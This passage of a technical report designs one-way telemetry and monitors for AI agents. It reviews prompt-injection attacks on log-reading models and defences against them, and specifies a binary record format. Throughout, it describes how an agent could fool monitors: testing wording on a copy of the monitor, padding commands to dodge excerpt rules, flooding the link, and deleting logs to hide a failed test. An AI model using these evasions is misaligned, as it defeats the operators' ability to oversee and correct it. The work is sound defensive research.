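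Distorting the attacker's text helped a little. In the hotel-booking application, the text could reach the agent only through web addresses, which encode spaces and many symbols as codes. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials there, compared with 97% in the social-network application. A restricted alphabet that makes text harder to read may therefore stop some attacks, but it is a poor main defence.

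Newer models may resist better. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models that could run commands. The share of trials in which a model ran the planted commands ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The zero comes from 160 trials, so the true rate could still be almost 2%, and perhaps higher because the trials repeated the same 32 texts. It also counts only commands that the model ran word for word, and a model that refuses to run anything can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

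A monitor on a one-way link can't repair or damage the system it watches, so the main danger is a wrong judgement. This is a good reason to give it no other tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found comparatively strong evidence for systems that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for systems that also make changes.

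### Attacks on models that read security logs

Security logs are an easy target because attackers write much of their content. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile, for *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. The attacks tried to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three commercial models, and up to 88.2%.

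An attack split across several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Filters that examine one entry at a time can miss it because no single entry looks hostile, but the model reads them all together. Agent telemetry could create this problem by accident, since a recorder has to split long texts into numbered parts. The monitor should reassemble each text before filtering it. This still wouldn't catch an agent that spread a message over several tool calls, so the filter also needs to examine the whole session.

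Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, more careful instructions to the model and checks on its output, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4%. They report a remaining vulnerability of 8.4%. Even this rate could be too high, because an agent can write hundreds of records in a session. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success.

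### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to put markers around each field and tell the model that everything between them is data. The model still receives the full text of every field.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compared this defence with two extensions. One also removed suspicious keywords, and the other restricted the model's output to fixed choices. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, 120 of which were malicious and contained injected text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

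| Defence | Average over all attacks and tasks | False claims of authority, when classifying | Imitations of the log's structure, when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Marked fields and keyword removal | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and fixed outputs | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages look reassuring partly because they include attacks that almost never worked. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions had no effect on classification, and attacks disguised as encoded text failed in every test. An attacker would choose the methods that work, so the last two columns are a better guide to the risk.

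Marking worked fairly well against false authority but poorly against text that imitated the log's own structure. A monitor can make such imitation harder by giving each record a new random marker that the agent can't predict. Length-prefixed fields help because the software knows exactly where to place the markers. An agent can still lie convincingly without imitating any marker.

Summaries were the riskiest task. In the 96% result, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called the malicious entry harmless. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

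These figures come from one small model and synthetic logs, and Pandey and Bhujang did not test attackers who revise their text after seeing the model's response. A one-way link likewise prevents an agent from seeing the monitor's response. But if the agent knows which model the monitor uses, it could practise on another copy. The agent might also be a copy of that model, and could then test its wording on itself.

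*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool in which a model reads sample log lines and then writes a program to search the full log. Its instructions tell the model to treat the samples as examples of the format, not as commands. The paper says such measures are no guarantee, because a hostile line could lead the model to write a program that passes the safety checks but returns wrong results.

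Developers can train a model to rank the operator's instructions above a user's, and a user's above text from tools. This ranking also comes with no formal guarantee, according to *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, a review of these defences on the personal website wal.sh.

### An isolated reader with four verdicts

A stronger defence keeps the text away from the model that makes the decisions. FIDES, a 2025 design for protecting AI agents, uses this approach. For agent telemetry, it could work as follows:

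1. An isolated model reads one record. It has no tools, no network connection and no memory of other records.
2. It returns a number: 0 for no concern, 1 for unclear, 2 for suspicious or 3 for urgent.
3. A short program checks that the output is one of these four numbers. It replaces anything else with 1.
4. The main monitor receives the number and the record's sequence number, but none of the text.

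A choice among four verdicts carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The agent's reasoning takes up 86 bytes, or 688 bits, so the verdict that the main monitor receives is less than 0.3% of that size. Over 1,000 records, the verdicts carry at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Even if the agent controlled every verdict, the main monitor would see only a list of numbers from 0 to 3, with nothing to indicate that they encode a sentence.

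This limit doesn't make the verdicts correct. To hide its misbehaviour, an agent only has to persuade the isolated model to output a 0 instead of a 3, and the model reads all the text that could persuade it. The closest measurement is Pandey and Bhujang's test with fixed outputs, in which the model had to label each entry benign, suspicious or malicious. A choice among three labels carries less than 1.6 bits, but false claims of authority led the model to label 33% of the malicious entries benign.

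That is more than double the 15% with marking alone, so restricting the output may have made the model easier to mislead. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false authority changed how the model weighed the evidence, and that having few choices then pushed it towards "benign". They didn't test this explanation separately. The fixed outputs did prevent free text from leaking, which is the protection they can reliably provide.

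A monitor can limit the damage from wrong verdicts by letting the isolated reader raise alarms but never cancel them. If a fixed rule flags the example command for deleting logs, a verdict of 0 should leave that alarm in place. An agent could still keep the reader from raising an alarm, or provoke false ones to waste the operator's time. Pandey and Bhujang recommend a similar restriction for models that propose responses to attacks. The model may recommend doing nothing only if a program can check the evidence for that recommendation.

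The reader should also see the user's message alongside the agent's reasoning, each labeled with its author. If the agent claimed that the user had approved deleting the logs, the reader could compare that claim with the user's 29-byte message, which mentions only build files.

Adding detail to the verdict gives the agent more room to send information. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system whose model can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program. The model also supplies the target. An IPv4 network address adds up to 32 bits, and a file name could hold a whole sentence. Separate software therefore checks each target against a strict pattern before inserting it into a ready-made command.

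In a live exercise, the model sometimes chose an imprecise target or drifted to a different action, and the checks stopped both kinds of error before any command ran. But matching an address against a pattern can confirm only that it is well formed, not whether it belongs to an attacker or a customer.

The main monitor receives almost none of the content. Its input shows that the reasoning was suspicious, but not that it was aimed at hiding a failed test. Several narrow questions, such as "Does the agent mention a failed test?", would preserve more, but only on points that someone thought of in advance. Pasquini and colleagues raise a related concern that defences based on strict policies or expected behaviour are hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as investigating an incident.

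### Fixed rules and replaced fields

A rule that compares typed fields doesn't interpret prose, so an agent can't influence it with persuasive text. The agent can still try to corrupt the fields or avoid detection by staying within the rules.

Rules that search the text itself are easier to avoid. Koutidis and colleagues wrote a filter that looks for four kinds of disguise, including look-alike letters and zero-width characters. It caught all 50 disguised records in their tests and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless log lines. But the test set contained the same four disguises the filter was designed to undo, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The filter doesn't catch attacks written in ordinary language, and Koutidis and colleagues never treat a record as clean just because the filter found nothing.

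They compared this with screening by a model. Without protection, their model recognised 25.0% of 200 hostile records. Adding model checks before and after it raised that to 94.5%, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 0.1% and the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, one machine handling one record at a time could screen about 6,000 a day, so a busy one-way link would need a large queue or more machines.

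The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well such screening would protect an agent monitor. The team made the hostile records by placing harmful requests from public collections inside log entries, where many of them look plainly out of place. The detectors' failure in the AIOps tests suggests that a calmly worded but false explanation of a deletion would be harder to recognise.

Pasquini and colleagues instead replaced the untrusted text. Before deployment, their sanitiser, AIOpsShield, looks for fields that an outsider can write by sending a unique marker string through every public entry point it can find, then searching the telemetry for that string. A language model helps write templates for the affected records, and the team recommends that a person check them.

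While the system runs, fixed templates find each untrusted value and replace it with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the AIOps model can link ten errors to one user without seeing the name that user entered. People can still read the original telemetry.

The team created 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the online shop, then repeated the attacks, and none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the templates stop those attacks, but the team didn't test an attacker who searched for gaps in the templates. An entry point that the setup missed, or a log entry without a regular structure, could still let hostile text through.

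In a test of 12 fault-finding tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 with it, a difference that Pasquini and colleagues consider statistically insignificant. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run under both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss. The test found no obvious harm from the sanitiser, but it was too small to rule out a moderate drop in the success rate.

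The sanitiser works for servers because a user's name or browser seldom explains a fault, but it would do much more harm in agent oversight. In the example session, the agent's words are the evidence of concealment, and the sanitiser would replace them with "Reasoning#2" and "Command#3".

Part of the method still applies. A recorder can identify the fields the agent writes without marker strings, and length-prefixed fields avoid the uncertain step of matching text against templates. The software could replace only the values that matter least, such as invented file names, and keep a typed description of each. For example, "Deleted Folder#1 (build output) and Folder#2 (logs)" would preserve the important part of the command. An isolated reader or a person would still have to read the reasoning.

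### When the reader is a person

A person who finds an instruction in a log may wonder why it is there. Pasquini and colleagues point out that server logs have no legitimate reason to contain advice on fixing a fault, yet the models accepted that advice in most trials. An experienced engineer would probably be more suspicious. Wording that deceives one copy of a model is also likely to deceive the others, whereas people vary more. An agent can test its wording on a copy of the monitor's model, which it can't do in the same way with a particular analyst.

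People get tired, may believe a confident explanation, and read slowly. A session of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Models will therefore do most of the reading, and people will often see only a model's summary of a session.

Such summaries can make a false story more convincing. In the AIOps tests, the agents often added true details to the attacker's explanation. One looked up the exact version of the server software and presented it as the cause of the errors. The attacker hadn't supplied this version number and couldn't have found it publicly. A reviewer who checked the number would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis.

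To avoid this, analysts should read the original text of some sessions and write down their own judgement before they see a model's verdict. Some of these sessions should come from random openings of the escrow, so that the sample can include ones the model wrongly marked "no concern". The analyst's screen should label each field with its author and display the agent's text as plain characters, without active links or formatting.

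A person can also provide the return path that the data diode lacks. If someone believes a message from the agent, they can phone the operator, restore a permission or switch off an alarm. Analysts therefore need a rule against acting on any request in the telemetry before confirming it through a separate source, such as the user who assigned the task.

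## Combining the options in one record format

An operator can send numbers for every event, a short excerpt in a restricted alphabet, and a digest that identifies the full text. The record below combines all three. It is an example, not a published standard, and it assumes that one recorder monitors one agent.

### Layout and grammar

Every record begins with a fixed part of 58 bytes:

| Bytes | Field | Content |
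|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version | 1 |
| 2–9 | Sequence number | Counts up from 1 |
| 10–17 | Time | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| 18 | Event type | A number from 1 to 7 |
| 19–20 | Tool number | An entry in the operator's tool table |
| 21–22 | Exit code | The tool's exit code, or 256 if it stopped without one |
| 23–26 | Text length | The number of bytes in the full text |
| 27–58 | Digest | SHA-256 of a secret salt followed by the full text |

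An excerpt of up to 64 printable ASCII characters may follow, so a record is 58 to 122 bytes long. The recorder replaces each forbidden byte with a single question mark, so the excerpt is never longer than the text.

Each UDP packet carries one whole record. The operating system reports the packet's size, so the excerpt doesn't need a length field, which might not match the actual size. The Ethernet frame around the packet has a 32-bit checksum that detects nearly all random damage. An archive that joins records into one file has to add a length prefix to each.

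In the grammar below, `u8`, `u16`, `u32` and `u64` are numbers of one, two, four and eight bytes. Brackets enclose a number's permitted values, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

```
record    = u8(1)  u64(1 or more)  u64(any)  event
event     = text | call | result | heartbeat
text      = u8(1, 2, 3 or 6)  u16(0)      u16(0)       content
call      = u8(4)             u16(0..63)  u16(0)       content
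result    = u8(5)             u16(0..63)  u16(0..256)  content
heartbeat = u8(7)             u16(0)      u16(0)       u32(0)  spec
content   = empty | full
empty     = u32(0)  32 zero bytes
full      = u32(1..1048576)  32 bytes  excerpt
excerpt   = 0..64 bytes, each 32..126, no more than the text length
spec      = the 32-byte digest of the format's specification
```

Type 1 is a user message, type 2 is the agent's reasoning, and type 3 is a message from the agent. Type 6 continues a text longer than 1,048,576 bytes. Type 7 is a heartbeat, which the recorder sends every ten seconds even if the agent does nothing. Unused fields must contain zeros, so the recorder can write each fixed part in only one way.

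The digest accounts for 32 of the 58 bytes. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*'s tests, OpenTelemetry records in a compact binary encoding averaged 148.6 bytes. The Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP) uses far fewer, partly because it sends the first sequence number and the starting time once per batch. On a one-way link, self-contained records are worth the extra bytes because the monitor can read each one even if others are lost.

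### The recogniser's checks

The recogniser copies the packet into its own memory, so that no other program can change it halfway through, and makes ten checks in this order:

1. The packet has between 58 and 122 bytes.
2. The version is 1.
3. The sequence number is not 0.
4. The event type is between 1 and 7.
5. The tool number is between 0 and 63 for a call or a result, and 0 for anything else.
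6. The exit code is between 0 and 256 for a result, and 0 for anything else.
7. The text length is at most 1,048,576, and 0 for a heartbeat.
8. If the text length is 0, the digest is all zeros or, for a heartbeat, matches the specification's digest.
9. The packet's size minus 58 is no greater than the text length.
10. Every byte after the 58th is between 32 and 126.

The recogniser quarantines any packet that fails a check. It accepts any timestamp, because otherwise a wrong clock on the recorder's side could put every record in quarantine.

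The only arithmetic on lengths is the subtraction in check 9, which can't go below zero because check 1 has already established the minimum size. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro et al., 2022) describes 3D, a language for writing binary formats that EverParse turns into verified C code. EverParse can enforce this order of checks, because it rejects a description containing a subtraction unless an earlier condition rules out a negative result. The description of UDP's header took 27 lines, and EverParse processed it in under five seconds.

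A separate program then compares each record with earlier ones to check for missing sequence numbers, timestamps that go backwards, and results without a matching call. It should warn about these problems rather than reject the records, since a late packet can cause any of them.

### One shell call, from recorder to escrow

In the example session, the shell call is the third event. If it takes place at 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, the recorder produces these 77 bytes, shown here in hexadecimal with one field per line:

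```
01
00 00 00 00 00 00 00 03
00 00 01 a1 15 97 4e 80
04
00 03
00 00
00 00 00 13
(32 bytes of digest)
72 6d 20 2d 72 66 20 62 75 69 6c 64 2f 20 6c 6f 67 73 2f
```

The first `03` is the sequence number and the second is the shell's entry in the tool table. The `13` is hexadecimal for 19, the length of the command. The last line contains the whole command, `rm -rf build/ logs/`, because it fits within the excerpt's limit.

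The record passes through these stages:

1. The recorder saves the command before the harness runs it, then sends the 77-byte record. If the operator uses escrow, the recorder also encrypts the command and its salt and sends them in separate packets. Each of these has a sequence number, an offset into the encrypted text and up to 1,024 bytes of that text.
2. A packet store on the monitor's side writes everything to disk without parsing it.
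3. The recogniser makes its ten checks and passes on the fields.
4. The rule-based monitor reads tool number 3 and searches the excerpt for "rm -rf". It finds two folder names and compares them with the list for this task, which contains only `build/`. It raises an alarm.
5. The escrow store files the encrypted text under number 3. After the alarm, an inspector decrypts the session's texts, checks each digest and reads the reasoning about the failed test.

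Each component needs only some of the bytes:

| Component | What it interprets | What it copies or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | The kind of event, the tool's name and the exit code | The meaning of the text |
| Packet store | Nothing | The whole packet |
| Recogniser | The numbers other than the time, and each excerpt character separately | The time, and the digest of any text that isn't empty |
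| Rule-based monitor | The numbers, and the excerpt if a rule searches it | The digest |
| Isolated language model | The excerpt | Everything else |
| Escrow store | The sequence number and the offset | The encrypted text |
| Inspector | The digest, the salt and the full text | Nothing |

The operator should run these components as separate programs, so that a fault in one doesn't expose the others. *vCDS* (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues) describes a one-way transfer system built on seL4, a small operating system core with mathematical proofs of its security. The system's guard protects a separate return channel, with one part that uses a hash to check that data hasn't changed and another that filters packets by address and port.

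The system moved and processed about 151 million bytes per second, 29.7% less than ordinary Linux programs sharing memory. That is more than a million full-sized telemetry records per second, so isolation would probably not slow an agent monitor noticeably.

### Three settings compared

The operator can send the fixed part alone, add excerpts, or also put the raw text in escrow. The sizes in this table assume that texts average 2,000 bytes.

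| | Fixed part only | Fixed part and excerpts | Excerpts and escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answerable at once | Which tool ran, when, in what order and with what exit code | Also what short commands and short user messages contained | The same as with excerpts |
| Questions answerable after opening | None, unless the source has kept the text | None, unless the source has kept the text | Also what the agent wrote in full and what the tools returned |
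| Bytes for 1,000 events | 58,000 | At most 122,000 | About 2.2 million |
| Parser checks | 8 | 10 | 12, and more when an inspector opens a text |
| Agent-written bytes that a reader sees in the example session | 0 | 83 | 83 at first, 105 after opening |

With only the fixed part, check 1 requires exactly 58 bytes, and checks 9 and 10 no longer apply. Escrow adds one check on the size of each packet and another on where the packet's piece of text ends.

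In the example session, excerpts make the largest difference to what the monitor can detect. The user's 29-byte request and the 19-byte command both fit in full, so the monitor can see that the agent deleted more than the user asked for. The excerpts add only 112 bytes across the four records. Escrow also provides the motive, but only after somebody decides to look.

Excerpts also weaken the privacy that escrow provides. A salt can't keep a short text private if the excerpt already contains all of it.

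### Choosing the excerpt

The recorder should select the excerpt by a fixed rule. If the agent could choose, it would choose something harmless.

The simplest rule is to keep the first 64 characters, but it fails on the example session's reasoning. The excerpt would be:

`The build folder is large. I will also delete the logs so the fa`

The cut removes "failed test is not seen", which is the evidence of concealment. This happens by accident, but an agent that knows the rule could exploit it deliberately:

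`echo "Cleaning up old build output before the next test run starts"; rm -rf logs/`

The first 64 characters of this command contain only part of the harmless message. Keeping the first 32 and last 32 characters instead would reveal the deletion, unless the agent put a second harmless message at the end.

A random position is harder to exploit but rarely captures the relevant words. A 2,000-byte text has 1,937 possible 64-byte windows, and a 30-byte clause in the middle fits completely inside 35 of them, so the recorder would capture the whole clause only 1.8% of the time.

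The recorder could instead keep the characters around words such as "delete" or "hide". That would work better on careless agents, but an agent could avoid those words or plant one early in the text so that the recorder takes the excerpt from there. Having a language model choose the excerpt would expose the recorder to prompt injection.

Any selection rule misses problems in the data it leaves out. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured a similar effect with models that checked whether one customer's data leaked to another. The models compared responses to the same request while the other customer's data varied. When they compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared the whole response, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless wording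 varied between runs.

A sensible compromise is to set a different rule for each type of event. The record should include excerpts of user messages and tool calls so that the monitor can compare the request with the action. Omitting the reasoning excerpt cuts the agent-written text that a reader sees in the example session from 83 bytes to 19, and the monitor can still find the unauthorised deletion.

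Tool results are the best candidates to leave out, because outsiders often write them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a model that never saw tool results. For each call that a fixed check had flagged, the model reviewed the user's request, a plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call itself. It cleared 22% to 25% of the harmless calls and none of the 226 to 242 harmful ones. However, the attackers did not adapt their text to the reviewer, and an agent can copy hostile text into a call's arguments, which the reviewer does see.

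Operators should also measure how often the excerpt cuts a text short. If most commands exceed 64 characters, raising the limit may work better than refining the selection rule.

### Finding missing records

If records 1, 2 and 4 of the example session arrive, the monitor can detect that record 3 is missing. It can also infer part of record 3's contents, because the result in record 4 includes the shell's tool number. If the encrypted copy of the command arrived separately, an inspector can recover the rest.

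UDP packets can arrive out of order, so the monitor should wait a few seconds before it reports a gap. Each heartbeat uses the next sequence number, so the monitor detects the loss of the latest record within about ten seconds. If the heartbeats stop too, the link or the recorder has failed.

Sending every record twice reduces losses. If packets disappeared independently 1% of the time, the monitor would lose about 1 record in 100 without copies and about 1 in 10,000 with them. In practice, losses tend to come in bursts, when the receiver falls behind, so the second copy should follow several seconds after the first. An agent could try to cause a burst of losses by making thousands of calls, so the monitor should treat a gap after a sudden rise in traffic as suspicious.

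The recorder must number each event before it puts the record in any queue. Otherwise, a record lost when the queue overflows leaves no gap in the numbering.

A recorder that crashed and started again at 1 would produce duplicate numbers. ATP avoids this by adding an identifier for each restart. The example record has no such field, so its recorder could reserve numbers on disk in blocks of 1,000 and begin a new block after a crash. The monitor would then report a gap of up to 1,000 records, which an operator can compare with the time of the restart. Eight bytes provide enough numbers for more than 500,000 years, even at a million events per second.

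Marking gaps explicitly helps a model that reads the records. The tests in *Agent-Native Telemetry* included 60 questions about whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one had a fault. With conventional telemetry, the models wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time, because they either invented errors or mistook lost packets for failures. They made no such mistakes when ATP confirmed that the records were complete.

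### Changing versions without a reply

The recorder can't ask which versions the monitor understands, so people have to coordinate the change. Suppose version 2 adds the seven bytes of typed fields that classify each operation and its target. The operators could introduce it as follows:

1. They install a version 2 recogniser on the monitor next to the old one. The first byte of each packet determines which of the two receives it.
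2. They test it with sample packets that they bring over by another route, such as a disk.
3. They upgrade the recorder, which sends every event in both versions for a week under the same sequence number.
4. They check that the shared fields agree in each pair of records.
5. The recorder stops sending version 1, and the monitor stops accepting it from the link. Investigators keep the old recogniser for reading the archive.

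If someone upgrades the recorder before the new recogniser is installed, the monitor quarantines every packet. It keeps the original bytes, so the operators can process the packets once they install the recogniser, although any alarms would be late.

A version number works only if people remember to change it. If a developer switches the time from milliseconds to microseconds but leaves the version at 1, every record still passes, because the recogniser accepts any time value. ATP prevents this kind of mistake by identifying each record layout with a SHA-256 digest of its description, so any change to a field or unit produces a new identifier.

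The example format uses this idea in its heartbeats, which carry the digest of the whole specification, including the tool table. If the recorder and the monitor have different specifications, the next heartbeat fails check 8. This check detects changes to the specification file, but not code that no longer follows the specification.

### Measuring lost detections

To find out what each setting costs, operators can replay recorded sessions with known misbehaviour:

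1. They collect bad sessions and clean ones that involve similar work, such as authorised deletions.
2. People label each session from the full transcript without seeing any monitor's verdict, as Dubois and colleagues recommend.
3. The recorder converts every session into records at each of the three settings.
4. The operators run a suitable monitor at each setting and adjust its threshold so that the false positive rate is the same, for example 1%.
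5. They count the bad sessions that the monitor catches with the full text but misses at each setting.

If the monitor catches 299 bad sessions with the full text and catches all of them again with excerpts, the operators can be about 95% confident that excerpts lose fewer than 1% of such detections. The escrow setting needs two results, one before opening and one after, and the second must account for how often the opening rule selects a bad session.

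A theoretical limit helps with interpreting the scores. Xu uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases that a monitor flags and the share of good cases that it passes. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probability distributions of records from good and bad cases, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records. If the set with the largest difference contains 60% of the records from bad sessions and 40% of those from good ones, TV is 0.2 and no monitor can exceed 60% accuracy on an equal mix of the two. Removing a field can't increase TV, so the fixed part alone can never have a higher limit than the fixed part with excerpts.

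A real monitor may fall well below the limit. In one of Xu's tests, the wrong answers were obvious, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a related comparison, telling models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A low score can therefore come from the monitor rather than the format. Operators should test a simple program as well as a model, and tell the model exactly what to look for.

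Published tests cover parts of this comparison. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes detectors trained on data that closely resembles the fixed part: the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. One detector scored 0.640 with those fields and 0.891 with the first 512 characters of the arguments and the response. Another type of detector scored 0.975 with the text.

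The difference is large, but it may overstate the value of text. Eight models produced the harmless sessions and only one produced the attacked sessions, so a detector could have learned to recognize that model's style. The attackers also changed tool inputs and outputs, which is different from an agent misbehaving on its own. A 64-character excerpt would probably do worse than a 512-character one.

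Zavrak also found that the score without text rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, because the detector had learned which tools each task used. Operators who train a detector should therefore test it on tasks that were not in the training data.

Shavit's results are more encouraging for the fixed part. They come from replayed sessions of an older agent that attackers had tried to hijack through tool results. Before each task, a model listed the tools the user's request should need, along with limits on their arguments and order. Enforcing the full plan cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and a monitor can check tool numbers against such a list without reading arguments.

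That result depends on the agent having narrow tools, for jobs such as sending email or making payments. If the agent had a shell, the shell's permitted tool number would cover almost any action. At a false positive rate of 5%, general statistics on tool use, timing and the variety of arguments caught only 7% to 12% of hijacked sessions, compared with 76% for the plan. Shavit also tried a current agent, but none of the attacks on it succeeded even without protection, so the method still lacks a live test.

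### Fuzzing the recogniser

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes and wrong decisions. Swamy and colleagues report results for a comparable recogniser, a set of verified parsers that replaced handwritten ones in the part of Windows that handles network traffic for virtual machines. Fuzzing by a separate team found no bugs in the parsing code, nor did several days of testing with a tool that chooses inputs by analysing the program.

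The new parsers also made several existing fuzzers ineffective, because the parsers rejected every input from those fuzzers before it reached the code behind them. The developers then began using the format descriptions to generate valid messages.

The example record would cause the same problem. Only about one random 58-byte packet in 70 trillion would pass all the checks, so a fuzzer that sent a million packets per second would need about two years to get one through. Testers should start from valid records and change one field at a time, concentrating on values at the limits:

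- packets of 57, 58, 122 and 123 bytes
- event types 0, 1, 7 and 8
- tool numbers 63 and 64, and exit codes 256 and 257
- a 20-character excerpt for a 19-byte text
- excerpt characters with the codes 31, 32, 126 and 127.

Each test needs an expected answer, because checking only for crashes would miss a recogniser that accepts everything. A second recogniser, written independently from the grammar, can provide that answer. If the two disagree, one of them has a bug or the grammar is ambiguous. Testers should also re-encode every accepted record from its fields and confirm that the bytes match the original. Finally, they should send valid records with hostile excerpts through the alarm software, the database and the analyst's screen, since the recogniser will let those excerpts through.
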